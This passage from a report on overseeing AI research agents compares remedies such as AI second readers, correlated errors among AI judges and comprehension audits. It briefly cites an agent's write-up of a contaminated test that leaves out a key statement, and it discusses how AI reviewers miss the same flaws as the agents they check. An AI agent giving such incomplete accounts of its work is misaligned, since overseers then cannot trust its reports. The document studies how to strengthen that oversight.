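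This sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either at screening or between screenings (interval cancers). It rises if radiologists miss fewer dangerous cancers, but also if they find more slow-growing ones that would not have surfaced before the next screening. Interval cancers fell by only 12 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

In interim results, AI also cut the number of readings by 44 percent. If an audit could achieve the same saving, the same staff could cover 1.8 times as many items. Together with the higher sensitivity, that would nearly double *n*·*s*.

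An AI developer can't count on results like these from an AI reviewer. Breast-screening AI learns from many past mammograms for which doctors later established whether the woman had cancer. No comparable collection exists for flaws in AI research, and an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of flaws as the agent whose work it checks.

Litvak's benchmark is closer to research review. He planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and cost about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again did not uncover further errors, but adding a different model did.

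The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader cannot rule out that they tried many analyses and published only the best. The agent's write-up of the contaminated test has the same kind of omission.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how much work it would take to use these results. The best system made 512 comments, about 51 on each of the ten papers. If a person needs five minutes to judge a comment, that is more than four hours per paper. The 11 systems he ranks made 3,641 comments in total, many of them presumably duplicates. He also used a language model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand.

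### Nine judges and two votes

A group of AI reviewers is worth far fewer independent reviewers, because their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For two reviewers with equal miss rates, this correlation equals *a* in the nuclear model, so the average pair of these models falls between moderate and high dependence.

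If *m* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent judges they are worth is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)·*r*).

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges can never raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of all pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Weighting the models with the Dawid–Skene method did not help much either.

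Judging sentences is very different from auditing experiments, and people often disagree about these pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds the same pattern with other judges. A panel of ten was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and shared errors remained across different model families, prompts and training runs.

Litvak's results look more encouraging, but his 11 systems also tended to miss the same errors. Seven errors got past all of them. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of even one getting past them all would have been only about 1.5 percent. The best system missed 29 percent of the errors, so two independent systems that good would both have missed about 8.4 percent (0.29 × 0.29), or about eight errors. All 11 systems together therefore did only slightly better than those two would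 have.

Two independent reviewers can still do much better than one, since misses fell from 29 to 7. The benefit depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it, which raises sensitivity but also keeps every system's false alarms. A majority vote reduces false alarms but discards any flaw that only one system flagged.

Pairing an AI with a person probably produces more varied criticisms than pairing two AIs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging criticisms of 82 scientific papers by people and AI systems. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21 percent of their points, compared with only 3 percent for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers were limited to five points per paper, while people averaged nearly nine, so the AI reviewers may have overlapped more because they all picked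 the most prominent problems. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect points than the best-rated human on each paper, often because they did not know a subfield's conventions or lost track of material spread across several files.

Gusev and Bernal Neira had a fresh agent review every result that their groups of AI agents produced. A fresh agent has no memory of the earlier work and no bias towards it, but if it runs on the same model, it may well miss the same errors. They call the error rate of this kind of review an open research question. For mathematical results, they could also use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step without relying on another model's judgement, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one the researchers cared about.

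### Asking people to explain the work

Comprehension audits, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026, test whether anyone understands an agent's work. An auditor who has learned how the developer's systems work picks a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a training recipe, and reads its code and records. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, where they must explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they obtained the results. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions.

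The auditors expect the team to understand the design, code and process thoroughly, and to be reasonably familiar with the findings and analysis. At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to explain model behavior that the field as a whole can't explain. The team passes, passes conditionally or fails. After a failure, the developer must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A unit that keeps failing loses its permission to release systems.

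This could expose rubber-stamping that a log would not. If an auditor asked how the team knew the test problems were new to the model, someone who had read only the agent's summary would have no answer. The accountability experiments give some reason to expect people to check more if they might have to explain their work. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which using AI weakened developers' understanding of an unfamiliar programming library and their ability to read and debug code.

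But a comprehension audit tests whether a team understands its experiment, not whether the experiment is sound. Under the proposed rules, an error of scientific judgement is not a failure of comprehension, although the auditors should mention it in their recommendations. A team could understand its experiment in detail, make an honest mistake about contamination and still pass. The audit therefore can't replace a search for flaws, and its failure rate doesn't estimate the share of experiments that are flawed.

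It also takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time spent bringing in the auditors and giving them access. Even then, if 10 percent of contributions would fail and the auditors recognised only half of the failures, 22 random audits would have a 68 percent chance of detecting at least one.

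Auditors who depend on a developer for income or access may hesitate to fail it, and few independent organisations have the expertise. Staff might study just before the meeting, which is why the notice is short. They might also take the blame for systems that nobody could have understood. Bodkin and colleagues want failures not to affect performance reviews, but a failure that halts a release would be hard to treat as blameless.

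No developer has yet tried the method, and the proposal describes its grading rules as immature. A pilot could show what the method costs and whether two auditors give the same grade. But if the pilot found few gaps in understanding, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

### Matching remedies to causes

The table rates how strongly the evidence supports using each remedy to review AI research. The workload limit is the kind that US rules set for cytology laboratories.

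| Remedy | Cause it mainly addresses | Size of the effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human reviewer | Fading attention, or lack of expertise if the two know different things | Two reviewers who each miss 10% both miss 1% to 5.5% | Weak: the dependence values are guesses, and most hospital checks were not independent |
| Breaks and rotation | Fading attention | Perhaps 7% over four hours, before the cost of the breaks | Weak: good laboratory results, but an uncertain decline in real work |
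| Limit on items per day | Pressure of volume | Unknown | Indirect: patent examiners with less time granted more patents |
| Accountability for accuracy | Trust in the agent's account | Fewer errors among students, no clear effect on pilots | Mixed |
| Forming a view first | Trust in the agent's account | Less overreliance in one experiment, no benefit in another | Conflicting |
| Required hands-on checks | Pressure of volume and trust in the agent's account | Misses fall from 10% to 1% | Weak: an expert estimate for errors that are plain to see |
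| Training | Lack of expertise | Share of major errors found rises from 24% to 33% | Moderate: a randomised trial with medical papers, in which the benefit may have faded |
| One AI system as a second reader | Fading attention and pressure of volume | Misses fall from 26% to 20% | Strong for mammograms, weak for research |
| Several AI systems together | Fading attention and lack of expertise | Misses fall from 29 to 7 in 100 planted errors | Moderate: one small benchmark, with false alarms unknown |
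| Audit agent with the full record | Lack of expertise and trust in the agent's account | Share of planted errors found rises from 0.7% to 9.7% | Weak: eight people and one paper |
| Comprehension audits | Rubber-stamping, whatever its cause | Unknown | None yet |
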